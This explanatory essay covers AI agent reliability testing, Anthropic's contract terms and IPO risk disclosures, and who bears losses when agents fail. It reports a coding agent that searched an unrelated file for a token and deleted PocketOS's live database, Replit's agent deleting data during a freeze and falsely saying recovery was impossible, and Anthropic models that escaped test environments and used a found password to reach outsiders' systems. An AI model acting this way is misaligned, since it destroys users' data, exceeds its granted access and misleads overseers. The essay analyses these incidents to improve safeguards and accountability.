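A perfect test score doesn't prove that a model never fails. OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would exceed the limits set for them. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of attempts without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of attempts. A model with no failures in 100 independent attempts could still have a true failure rate of about 3%.

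### Average success and repeated success

A seller may advertise that its agent completes 90% of tasks, but a shop needs the agent to get the same kind of task right day after day. If each attempt has an independent 90% chance of success, the agent will succeed twice in a row 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and eight times in a row only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). To have a 90% chance of eight successes in a row, it would need to succeed in 98.7% of single attempts. Even at 99%, an agent that handles 200 refunds a day would get through only about 13% of days without a mistake.

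The average also doesn't show how the failures are spread. For example, two agents could both average 90% across ten equally common kinds of request. One might have a 90% chance of success with every kind, while the other always succeeds with nine kinds and always fails with the tenth, such as orders that arrive in two parcels. If each agent tries every kind eight times, the first can be expected to succeed all eight times with 43% of the kinds, and the second with 90%. The second agent is much easier to manage because the shop can send two-parcel orders to an employee, whereas the first could get any refund wrong.

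Yao, Shinn and colleagues at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, introduced a test of this consistency in *τ-bench* (2024). In the test, a language model plays a customer, and the agent has to help while following a written policy and using tools to look up or change records. A program then compares the database with the correct final state. The retail version has 115 tasks, including returns, exchanges and address changes, in an invented shop with 500 users and 1,000 orders, according to *CAST* (2026), a paper on training such agents. A second version simulates an airline.

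The measure is called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. Testers run each task several times and calculate the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in three of four attempts, three of the six possible pairs contain only successes, so its pass^2 for that task is 50%. The testers then average over all tasks. Developers also use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That measure suits mathematical proofs, where a checker can pick out the correct attempt, but not refunds, which a shop needs to get right the first time.

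In 2024, GPT-4o, then one of the best models for this work, completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 in the retail version was below 25%. Those scores are out of date, since far more capable models have replaced it. Pass^8 scores for agents now on sale are hard to find, so a buyer who sees only an average should ask for the pass^8 score as well.

*MUA-RL* (2025) describes a newer version of the test, tau2-bench, which adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer also has to act, as when a support agent talks someone through repairing a connection. Another newer version, tau-trait, varies the simulated customers' personalities and adds telehealth. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends the original test for measuring consistency, partly because its long conversations show how errors accumulate.

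### What the tests leave out

Each tau-bench task has a single correct outcome under the policy, but real returns policies have gaps, and a shop's records contain duplicates and old addresses. The retail agent in the test has 15 tools, seven of which can change records. A real agent may be given a clerk's login and all the access that comes with it, and the test would not show what the agent does with access it doesn't need.

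Singapore AISI (2026), a public AI safety institute, examined that problem with its Korean counterpart in a joint test of whether agents leak data. They point out that businesses may give agents more data than a task requires so that the agents can search for the relevant part, and that connected systems can return information in formats that weren't in the model's training data. They recommend scoring capability and safety separately. An agent could settle a refund correctly but also tell the shopper another customer's address. A test that checked only the database would count this as a success, because the refund would be recorded correctly.

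Tau-bench also doesn't include attackers. Its simulated customers have ordinary errands, and none attempts prompt injection. System cards report tests of such attacks, but a general test cannot cover everything that a particular shop's agent will read.

Buyers can use records of real failures for ideas about what else to test. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) collects 487 public disclosures, merges duplicate reports, and separates weaknesses that researchers demonstrated from harm that occurred. Buyers cannot calculate a failure rate from it, because nobody knows how many agent runs ended without incident or how many failures stayed private.

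The most informative test is probably one the customer runs on its own past cases, in a copy of its systems, with the same permissions the agent will have once deployed. The shop could replay fifty old complaints eight times each and plant hostile instructions in a few. Few small shops have a copy of their systems or anyone to build one, so they would need the agent provider to supply a sandbox, a safe place to run the test. Of the 13 business platforms in the Index, seven describe safeguards customers can set up but document no sandbox.

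## Anthropic's contracts and prospectus on who bears the loss

Testing makes costly mistakes less likely, but some will still happen, and who pays for them depends largely on the contract. Anthropic publishes its standard contracts, and before selling shares to the public in 2026, it also had to tell investors how those contracts might fail to protect it.

### Which contract applies

Anthropic has one contract for individuals and another for businesses, and the same agent can fall under either. According to Anthropic, the consumer terms govern the Free, Pro and Max plans, including Claude Code and Claude Cowork when used through those plans. The commercial terms govern the Team and Enterprise plans and the API, which other companies' software uses to call Anthropic's models. A freelance programmer who runs Claude Code on a Max plan therefore has a consumer contract, even if the code is for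 a bank. If the bank has an Enterprise plan, its own programmers use the same tool under the commercial terms.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) took effect on 8 October 2025. A parallel version with the same date makes an Irish subsidiary the other party to the contract. The current *Commercial Terms of Service* is undated, but in May 2026 ConductAtlas, a website that summarises companies' terms, gave its effective date as 17 June 2025.

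| Subject | Consumer terms (8 October 2025) | Commercial terms (17 June 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's actions | User is responsible for "all Actions" | Customer is responsible for all activity under its account |
| Checking | User should confirm outputs and actions independently | Customer judges whether outputs suit its purpose and whether a person should review them |
| Warranty of quality | None | None |
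| Anthropic's indemnity | None | Outsiders' intellectual property claims |
| Customer's indemnity | Claims arising from almost any use | Claims related to the customer's inputs or data, or to prohibited use |
| Liability cap | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Twelve months' fees |
| Exceptions to the cap | Only those the law imposes | Both sides' indemnities, and those the law imposes |

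### Responsibility for what the agent does

The consumer terms define "Actions" as what Claude does on a user's behalf, such as manipulating software, processing data or interacting with other systems. The user is responsible for all of them and accepts that they may contain errors or not turn out as intended. The user also promises that directing Claude to take them will not break any law.

The clause applies equally to actions the user asked for and actions Claude chose. If Claude misreads a request to delete some emails and deletes far more than the user meant, the user is also responsible for the extra deletions.

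The commercial terms have no equivalent definition. They cover "Outputs", the responses that Anthropic's services generate, and require the customer to evaluate whether an output is appropriate before using it. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024) already included that duty thirteen months before the public could try Claude Code, when an output was usually something a person read. In the refund loop, the output is a tool call that the harness may carry out within a second, so a shop can evaluate it only by setting rules in advance, such as the $100 limit, or by adding an approval step.

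The account clause fills most of this gap because it makes the customer responsible for all activity under its account. A lawyer could still argue that the clause covers only the customer's account with Anthropic, and so doesn't cover a deletion in the customer's own cloud storage.

Anthropic supplies its services "as is" under both contracts, which means the buyer accepts them with any faults. It does not promise businesses that outputs will be accurate, complete or error-free, so a customer who wants compensation needs to show more than a wrong result.

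### Indemnities in each direction

Anthropic promises to defend a business customer if an outsider claims that the customer's paid use of the service, or its outputs, infringed intellectual property rights. It will also pay any judgment the outsider wins. It makes no such promise for a mistaken refund, a deleted database or a false accusation.

Even the intellectual property promise is weaker for agents than for chatbots. It excludes claims to the extent that they arise from combining Anthropic's services with other technology or content. A refund agent is such a combination because it connects the model to a shop's database and a payment service. If the model reproduced copyrighted code, the claim would probably not arise from the combination, so the promise should still apply.

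In return, the customer promises to defend Anthropic against outsiders' claims "related to" data that the customer or its users supplied, or to uses that Anthropic prohibits. Suppose the delivery driver whom the refund agent wrongly accused of theft sues Anthropic as the model's developer. The accusation began with a shopper's complaint, which is an input, so Anthropic could ask its customer, the company that rents out the refund agent, to take over the case. That company might try to pass the cost on to the shop under the contract between them.

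The customer's promise does not apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's fraud, wilful misconduct, breach of contract or violation of law. The list does not mention ordinary negligence, though the driver's case would probably rest on it. The two companies could dispute whether negligence counts as a violation of law.

Individuals get worse terms. They must cover Anthropic's losses and legal costs from claims related to their use of the service or to the service's actions, even if they did nothing wrong, and Anthropic makes no similar promise to them.

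### What the cap does to a large loss

A hypothetical wholesaler pays Anthropic $60,000 a year for an agent that maintains its order records. The agent deletes the records, and the wholesaler loses $2 million. The contract caps Anthropic's liability at the last twelve months' fees. Unless an exception applies, the wholesaler can recover at most $60,000 and bears the other $1.94 million, or 97% of the loss.

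The customer may not recover even the $60,000. It first has to show that Anthropic breached a duty, which is difficult because the customer accepted the service "as is". The terms also exclude categories of loss, including lost profits, revenue, goodwill and data. If $1.7 million of the loss came from cancelled orders and $300,000 from rebuilding the records, the customer could not recover the first amount, and Anthropic could argue that the second is excluded as a loss of data.

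Small changes to the facts move the ceiling:

| Situation | Most the wholesaler could recover | Loss left with it |
|---|---|---|
| It has paid a full year's fees | $60,000 | $1,940,000 |
| It has paid three months' fees so far | $15,000 | $1,985,000 |
| The agent was a beta service | $1,000 | $1,999,000 |
| The owner used an individual plan at $100 a month | $600 | $1,999,400 |
| The $2 million is an infringement judgment that the indemnity covers | $2,000,000 | $0 |

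Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, an undated document that overrides the commercial terms, provides no indemnity for beta services, meaning those still on trial, and limits Anthropic's liability for them to $1,000 or a year's fees, whichever is less. Agents often reach customers at this stage, as Claude Code did when it came out as a research preview. An earlier version of the terms, also undated, stated that beta services "are not suitable for production use", meaning live work. The current version states that they "may not be suitable". Both versions include the $1,000 limit.

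The liability cap in the commercial terms covers negligence and strict product liability, even where Anthropic knew that such damage was possible. The terms list no exceptions apart from the indemnities, so gross negligence and breaches of confidentiality are capped at the same amount as a minor fault. But the cap applies only as far as the law allows. California law, which governs the contract for customers outside Europe, does not let a company contract out of responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury, and the European Union sets its own limits.

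A customer who wants to challenge the cap must usually try for 45 days to settle informally, then take the case to a single arbitrator in San Francisco or Dublin. Customers also give up the right to join a class action, so if one faulty update deleted the records of a thousand wholesalers, each would have to bring a separate case. Many would decide that $60,000 was not worth the legal fees. Arbitrators' rulings are usually private and do not bind later courts, so these cases would do little to settle the law.

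Large customers can ask for better terms, since Anthropic allows amendments that both sides sign. Such agreements are rarely public.

### How other sellers of coding tools compare

Anthropic's approach is common among companies that sell AI coding tools. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 legal documents covering nine of them: OpenAI's ChatGPT and its API, GitHub Copilot, Anthropic's Claude, AWS CodeWhisperer, JetBrains AI Assistant, Cursor, Replit, Sourcegraph Cody and Google's Gemini tools. The list started from an earlier survey of 90 coding assistants and included tools whose terms were publicly available. Two researchers read the documents independently, sorted the clauses under four headings (ownership, responsibility and liability, use of data, and delegated use), and discussed unclear cases until they agreed.

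Treude found that all nine providers give customers the rights to what the tool produces and make them responsible for whether it is correct and legal. OpenAI's users, for example, own the output but must evaluate it, with human review where appropriate. GitHub requires Copilot's users to make sure that its suggestions don't break the law or infringe anyone's rights. Treude argues that such terms treat whatever an agent does as an extension of what its user intended. That is reasonable when a programmer accepts suggestions one line at a time, but much less so when an agent plans and carries out a long series of changes.

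The providers differ more on who pays for lawsuits. Replit requires users to cover any loss it suffers because of their use of its platform. Cursor requires this only for unauthorised use, violations of law or of other people's rights, and content that users submit. JetBrains asks users to cover claims about both their inputs and the tool's outputs. OpenAI instead indemnifies business customers for outputs, unless they "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant safety features. Its indemnity also excludes beta services.

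OpenAI's condition gives customers a reason to keep safeguards on. But they could also lose their cover over a setting unrelated to the claim, depending on how strictly OpenAI interprets "relevant".

The study makes Anthropic look more different from Replit and Cursor than it is. Treude contrasts their indemnities with Anthropic's liability cap of $100 or the fees paid. But the Anthropic consumer terms that Treude examined, dated 8 October 2025, also contain a broad indemnity from the user. The study did not include Anthropic's commercial terms, so it compares some providers' promises to businesses with Anthropic's contract for individuals. Its evidence on AWS is also thin, because the only AWS document is a service level agreement from April 2023, which Treude does not quote in any of the findings.

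The documents were current on 12 February 2026, and all of them concern coding tools. Companies that sell customer-service agents, such as Salesforce and Sierra, may accept more of the loss, particularly where they charge for each completed task. A seller that charges nothing for a failed refund request gives up some revenue when its agent fails, but far less than it would by repaying the $5,000 that an agent sent to the wrong person.

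### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, the filing a company needs before it can sell shares to the American public. Reuters saw a version in September, and Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risks out of 335. Shareholders can sue over a serious risk that a company omits, so companies have good reason to make these lists long. A warning in a prospectus shows where a company's lawyers think its protection is weak, but it is not a forecast or an admission of fault.

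Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that customers and users could bring claims over rogue agents' actions and that the legal framework is uncertain. Anthropic's liability caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" against such claims, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, which takes the phrase from Reuters' account of the September version.

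A cap is unenforceable if a court refuses to apply it, for instance because it is unfair to consumers. An enforceable cap can still be inadequate, because it does not bind people who never signed the contract. Anthropic's commercial cap also applies to each customer separately, with no limit on the total for one incident. If a single fault harmed every business customer badly enough, the capped claims could add up to a full year of fees from all of them.

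*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's registration statement that claims may come "even where the customer configured, deployed, or supervised the agent". Anthropic's commercial terms, by contrast, make customers responsible for evaluating outputs and for everything under their accounts. The two are consistent, since a company can assign responsibility in a contract and still doubt that every court will respect it. The warning still offers customers some encouragement, because a customer who chose an agent's settings does not necessarily lose the case for that reason alone.

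Such claims could allege negligence, a defective product, a breach of consumer protection law or a failure to warn, according to *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026). Anthropic told investors that it is legally unsettled whether AI systems are products or services. The wholesaler would normally have to prove that Anthropic was careless if the agent is a service, but proving a defect might be enough if it is a product. Either way, the cap would apply to the wholesaler if it is enforceable, so the distinction probably matters more to outsiders, who face no cap.

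The company also said it was unclear when, or whether, an agent's action legally binds the person or organisation that deployed it. Suppose a shop's purchasing agent orders 5,000 kettles at $30 each when the shop wanted 50. If the order binds the shop, it owes the supplier $150,000 and can then try to recover the excess from the agent's provider, up to the cap. Otherwise, the supplier is left with the kettles.

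*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which discusses Indian law among others, treats such an order as binding if the agent was the deployer's instrument and acted within its scope. Agency law does not apply directly, because an AI agent is not a legal person. But the shop configured the agent, gave it credentials and let suppliers deal with it, and much the same facts would bind a shop to an employee's order. It is harder to decide whether an agent acted within its scope when it was allowed to order kettles but misjudged the quantity. The supplier could not have known about the mistake, which is a good reason to hold the shop to the order, unless the quantity was so odd that any supplier would have queried it.

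Despite these warnings, Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November, with trading due to begin on Nasdaq the next day and the sale due to close on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). The price was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic itself sold about 956 million of the shares, for roughly $79 billion before fees. With that much money, it could easily pay for one wholesaler's $2 million loss, so the cap mainly protects it against many such losses at once.

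### Why the contract cannot bind an injured outsider

A contract binds only the parties who agreed to it. Otherwise, two companies could agree, without the consent of anyone else, that nobody harmed by their product may sue.

If the accused driver proves his case against the refund agent's provider and a court awards him $80,000, the provider owes him the full amount, despite the $30,000 cap in its contract with the shop. The contracts then determine whether the provider can recover some of that money from the shop or from Anthropic. If the shop promised an indemnity but has since gone bankrupt, the provider bears the cost.

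Anthropic has disclosed a case in which an outsider was affected and there was no customer to share the blame. Almazora reports that an error during cybersecurity testing with an outside partner let four of Anthropic's models leave their test environments and reach real computer systems. One found a saved password and used it to gain administrator access to an outsider's system. It then collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed one person's personal data. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected. The system's owner and that person may have claims, and they did not accept Anthropic's liability cap by being affected by its test.

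### Should the customer bear the loss?

The first argument for leaving most of the loss with the customer is that the customer had more control over the risk. The wholesaler chose to let an agent maintain its order records, decided whether the agent could delete them, and knew how much they were worth. It could have kept a backup for far less than $2 million. Anthropic could see little of this, and it charged the same price whether the agent was tidying a spreadsheet or running the business. If the provider had to repay every loss, some customers would be less careful about permissions and backups.

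If the wholesaler had a 1% chance each year of losing $2 million this way, full compensation would cost the provider an average of $20,000 a year, a third of the $60,000 fee. At 3%, it would cost the whole fee. The provider would have to charge everyone more, including customers who keep good backups, unless it could tell which customers those were. A business that wants more protection can negotiate a higher cap or look for insurance.

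The provider, however, knows much more than the customer about how its agents fail. It sees failures across many customers, tests new versions and can fix a fault for all customers at once. A customer can narrow an agent's permissions but cannot retrain the model. The duty to check the agent's work is also hard to reconcile with the way sellers promote agents, which Reuters describes as able to run for days at a time. A customer who independently confirmed every action would save little by using one.

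Caps also weaken the provider's financial reason to make repairs. Suppose a known fault will cost ten customers $2 million each, and repairing it would cost the provider $1 million. The repair would prevent $20 million in losses. But if each customer pays $60,000 a year, the caps limit the provider's liability to $600,000, which is less than the cost of the repair. The provider may still fix the fault to protect its reputation and keep its customers, but that pressure is weaker when customers mistake a fault in the model for a problem with their own settings.

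The case for making the customer bear the loss is stronger where the customer ignored a clear risk than where the model or harness was at fault. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic analysis of agents that act through people's accounts, proposes a similar division, with responsibility going to whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control a risk. The agent provider would answer for actions outside the task it was given and for unsafe automation under its control. The account holder would answer for fraudulent instructions, unlawful uses and knowingly overriding required warnings. The analysis does not prove that this is the best rule, and its economic model is compatible with other rules.

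Under this division, the wholesaler would bear the loss if it had clicked past a clear warning that its records were about to be deleted. The provider would bear it if the agent had deleted them while doing an unrelated job. Anthropic's standard terms don't make this distinction, and the same $60,000 cap would apply in both cases.

A warning protects customers only if they have a real chance to act on it. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that an agent should describe a high-risk action and get the user's confirmation before taking it. High-risk actions would include any that are irreversible, affect outsiders, or have significant financial or legal consequences. A user could waive this protection, but the waiver would count against them only if it was informed, specific and proportionate to the risk. Accepting responsibility for "all Actions" when opening an account would be unlikely to count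 as specific.

This proposal would have made the wholesaler's case fairly simple, since deleting a company's order records is plainly high-risk. Refunds are harder because one $60 refund is trivial but a thousand mistaken ones cost $60,000, and asking the customer to confirm each one would bring back consent fatigue. A provider could instead require confirmation once the day's refunds passed a set total.

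Both proposals also depend on good logs. The wholesaler and the provider may agree that the records are gone but disagree about what the agent was asked to do, which warnings it gave and who approved the deletion. When the agent runs on the provider's computers, the provider probably has the logs that could settle this. *Delegation Rights* would therefore also hold the provider responsible for failing to keep the required logs.

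## The deletion of PocketOS's database by a coding agent

PocketOS is a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and customer records for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the live data those firms depend on. Cursor provided the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company Railway hosted the database.

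### From a login problem to a deleted database

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published the fullest account a day later, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He writes that the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found mismatched credentials. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. Crane does not explain why that looked like a fix, though an agent might expect a new volume to clear the error.

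To delete the volume, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that a program presents instead of a password. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to manage its services' web addresses, but Railway accepted it for every operation, including deletion. The agent sent a single request with the token and the volume's identifier. Railway's system confirmed that the token was valid and deleted the live data. This took nine seconds, and the backups that Crane could see also disappeared.

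| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 April | Another Railway customer deletes the wrong live volume with the same command |
| 24 April | The agent deletes PocketOS's volume; within ten minutes, Crane alerts Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on the social network X |
| 25 April | Rental firms open without their recent bookings; PocketOS falls back on a three-month-old backup; after more than 30 hours, Railway still cannot tell Crane whether it can recover the rest |
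| 26 April | Crane announces that Railway has recovered the data |
| 28 April | Railway publishes its account and announces a 48-hour delay on such deletions |
| 29 April | ABC News publishes a statement in which Cooper blames a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token, and an old part of Railway's system that lacked the delay |

The last four dates come from Leib's ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026). The timeline omits Cursor and Anthropic because neither had explained its part. ABC News had asked both for comment, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either when it reported the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

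The first people harmed had not chosen any of these products. On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers no longer had accounts in the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them. The data was recovered, but only after Saturday's customers had needed it.

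### Where the accounts conflict

Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. He conceded that Railway had not made the right choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access.

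Railway is right that narrower tokens existed, and one limited to staging should not have been able to delete the live volume. But the limits Abdelwahab describes for these tokens restrict where a token works, not what it can do there. He mentions finer permissions only for outside apps that log in through Railway. So a token for managing live web addresses might still have been able to delete live data, which was Crane's main complaint.

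They also disagree about the backups. Crane quoted a warning in Railway's documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups." Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. The recovery shows that a usable copy existed, but Crane could not see it or restore it himself, so he was without his data for two days.

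Another customer, antjanlaban (2026), asked on Railway's forum in *Postgress volume lost* whether the company could recover a volume deleted on 13 April. An employee replied that the command deleted data immediately and permanently, bypassing the 48-hour grace period that applied to deletions on Railway's website. The reply did not mention disaster backups, and the thread closed with no sign of a recovery. Crane's post had millions of views by the time ABC News covered it, and a customer who drew less attention might not have got the same help.

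Cooper and Crane both said that Cooper's team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. But Crane had publicly alerted Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion. Crane's post is inconsistent about what happened next. In it, Crane quotes a reply from Cooper ("That 1000% shouldn't be possible") but later complains that Cooper had not responded publicly. If the repair took half an hour, most of the delay came from reaching someone who could fix the problem.

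It is also unclear how a job in staging reached live data. Railway says an action in one of its environments cannot reach another. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, based on an interview in which Crane shared his screen, describes no infrastructure-level separation between staging and live data. ServiceNow sells a product for controlling agents, so it has an interest in blaming the surrounding systems.

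### Who could have stopped it

| Link in the chain | Who could have broken it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The agent treats deletion as a fix for a login problem | Anthropic, Cursor | Training to stop and ask; an approval step for destructive commands |
| The agent finds a working token | PocketOS | Keeping live credentials out of files the agent can read |
| The token works on live data | PocketOS, Railway | A token limited to staging, or to managing web addresses |
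| A job in staging affects the live system | PocketOS, Railway | Separate test and live systems, with separate credentials |
| Railway deletes the volume at once | Railway | Confirmation by a person; delayed deletion |
| The backups disappear too | PocketOS, Railway | A copy elsewhere that the same token cannot delete |
| Recovery takes two days | Railway | A published recovery procedure with a time limit |

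Railway could most easily have prevented its part in the deletion, because it had already built the delay. Deletions on its website used the delay, and Abdelwahab had described the software behind it in an earlier post. Railway only needed to apply the delay to requests from programs, which it did within days of the incident.

Railway's 48-hour wait before deleting a volume can confuse users. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon reported a fault because deleted volumes stayed on the list, and repeated the command several times before Railway explained the wait. An agent could easily make the same mistake. The wait is also rather short. If someone deletes a database on a Friday afternoon, the wait ends on Sunday afternoon, before a company that closes for the weekend would notice.

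An independent backup covers that case, and PocketOS could have made one without anyone's help. A nightly copy stored with a different company, protected by a password the agent could not access, would have reduced the loss from three months of bookings to one day's. Crane says he did not know how much power the token had, and Railway gave him no warning. He had less excuse on backups, since Railway's documentation described the problem.

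In *The AI Didn't Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There*, Priebe (2026), a lawyer at Seyfarth Shaw, blames the incident on weak controls rather than the AI and compares the agent to an unsupervised contractor with too much access. The comparison excuses the agent less than he suggests, because a contractor who searched unrelated files for a password and used it to delete a disk would share the blame, however careless the client had been. As with Amazon's Kiro, the agent chose to carry out a deletion that excessive access had made possible.

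### Why a missing permission is stronger than a written rule

PocketOS had given the agent written rules. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it quoted a rule against destructive git commands unless the user explicitly requested them. Git is a program that tracks changes to code, so the rule, read literally, did not cover a request to a hosting company. ServiceNow describes the rules more broadly, as a ban on destructive commands that the user had not requested.

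A rule of this kind is only more text in the model's input. The model usually follows it, but if the model produces a forbidden tool call anyway, the rule does not stop the harness from carrying it out. A permission, like the $100 limit on refunds, is enforced outside the model. If the token does not allow deletion, the server refuses the request.

Rare lapses add up, just as rare mistakes with refunds do. An agent that obeys a rule 99.9% of the time has about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 independent situations without breaking it. If the agent's token doesn't allow deletion, an attempt to delete data produces only an error message.

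An agent can also break a rule while trying to obey it. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If that is true, a rule against deleting live data would not have helped, because the agent did not realise that the data was live.

The agent's explanation of why it acted is weak evidence, though many headlines called it a confession. A model asked for its reasons will produce a plausible account, which may not match what caused the action. ServiceNow also asks whether Crane questioned the agent in the original session or a new one. The session log is better evidence because it records what the agent read and did before anyone asked it to explain.

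Restrictions in the harness can fail as well. Cursor's Plan Mode is supposed to limit the agent to reading until the user approves a plan. According to Crane, a Cursor employee acknowledged "a critical bug" in this mode in December 2025, after an agent deleted files despite an instruction to run nothing. Crane concludes that the systems holding the data must enforce the limits themselves.

Some toolmakers have gone further and removed the dangerous command. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, announced that version 8 of Prisma, a database tool, has no reset command. An agent with a powerful enough password could still delete the data another way. This was also the problem at PocketOS, which had never meant to let the agent delete live data but had left a token that allowed this where the agent could read it.

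### Approval requests that people read

An approval step might have stopped the deletion, depending on what the request looked like. The command identified the volume by a code beginning "3d2c42fb" and did not mention that the data was live. A developer who had already approved dozens of commands that afternoon could easily have approved this one. Crane does not state whether Cursor was set to ask him before running commands, so it is hard to judge how far Cursor's safeguards failed.

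Consent fatigue sets in because reading the requests almost never changes the answer. Suppose a developer receives 200 requests a day and one in 10,000 is dangerous, so she sees a dangerous one about every 50 working days. If she spends 20 seconds on each request, she will spend nearly 56 hours reading for each dangerous one she finds. Approving every request unread would give the same result on 49 days out of 50. If the agent asked only before deletions and changes to permissions, perhaps twice a day, one request in 100 would be dangerous, and checking them would take less than a minute a day.

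Crane wants a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. Requiring the user to type "DELETE" would slow down a person, but an agent can type the word. Requiring the volume's name has the same weakness if the agent can look it up, though it would at least help a human approver see what was about to be deleted.

Dayos, a company that automates office work, sorts its own IT requests by how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. An AI agent handles 60% of requests alone, including password resets, with a sample reviewed every two weeks. For another 30%, it investigates and proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not touch the remaining 10%, which include changes to live systems and permissions. PocketOS's credential mismatch resembles the failed connections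 that Dayos puts in the middle group, so under Dayos's rules PocketOS's agent would have written up a diagnosis and waited for an engineer's approval.

Delayed deletion makes this sorting easier. If a customer has two days to undo a deletion, a mistake does much less damage, and the company can request approval only for actions that nobody can reverse.

### Replit's deletion nine months earlier

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a platform on which people build applications by instructing an AI agent. On the ninth day, he discovered that the agent had deleted a live database, according to Tom's Hardware. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any changes to the live system. The agent could still make changes,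 so the freeze depended on the agent following it.

The agent then told Lemkin that the data was gone for good. Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation* that Lemkin tried to roll the database back anyway and recovered it. This second error could have been worse than the deletion, because a customer who believed the agent might have given up on data that was still there. Railway's screen and documentation misled Crane in a similar way. In both cases the data survived, but the customer had no reliable way to know that.

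On 20 July, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly admitted that the agent had deleted data from a live database during development work, and called this "unacceptable". California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that he promised to refund Lemkin "for the trouble" and to investigate. He gave no amount. A refund normally returns what the customer paid for the product, so it would not necessarily cover the value of lost data or the time spent recovering it.

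Replit's changes probably mattered more than the money. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on a development database could not damage a live one. NDTV reported that Replit was also developing a mode that would let users plan with the agent without risking their code. Masad pointed out that customers could already restore a whole project with one click, but that helps only those who know about the feature and do not believe an agent that tells them a restore is impossible.

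Replit could apologise for the whole incident because it supplied the agent, the workspace and the database. PocketOS got these from separate companies. Railway could change how its tokens and deletions worked but not Cursor's agent, and Cursor could not change Railway's backups. Each could truthfully point to someone else's mistake. Buying everything from one company makes it clearer whom to complain to, but how much a customer can recover still depends on the contract's liability cap.

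### Is published guidance becoming the standard of care?

In a negligence case, published guidance can help a court decide what counts as reasonable care. The most detailed guidance on agents before the PocketOS deletion was the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) had first released three months earlier. The government's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), called it the world's first comprehensive guide of its kind.

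IMDA advised companies to give agents only the access a task requires and to have a person approve irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data. PocketOS intended something similar, but its setup enforced neither measure. IMDA also told companies to check whether their suppliers offer features such as API keys with limited powers and, if not, to find another supplier or give the agent a narrower job. PocketOS did not realise that the token it used had full powers, which suggests that it had not made this check.

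Under another of IMDA's rules, people should not give an agent more authority than they have themselves. This rule would not have prevented the deletion. Crane was entitled to delete his own company's database, so an agent with all his authority would have complied with the rule.

IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. In a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, it recommends having the system enforce human approval where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a written instruction. It also suggests monitoring how quickly people respond to approval requests and how often they overrule the agent. Someone who approves a hundred requests in a row, each within a second, is probably not reading them. This advice appeared a month after PocketOS's loss, so it would be unfair to judge the company by it. The Replit deletion came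 before either version.

The framework is voluntary, though companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law explains. An American court would not have to follow it, but a claimant might not need it. Priebe points out that narrow permissions, separate backups and human approval for destructive actions are security principles decades older than AI agents, so PocketOS or Railway would struggle to argue that these precautions were unknown.

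Showing that other companies were equally careless would not be a complete defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, tugboats lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings because they had no working radios. Tug owners did not generally supply radios at the time, but the court held these owners liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. A short delay before deleting a customer's live data looks like a similarly obvious precaution, particularly for a company that already offers such a delay on its website.

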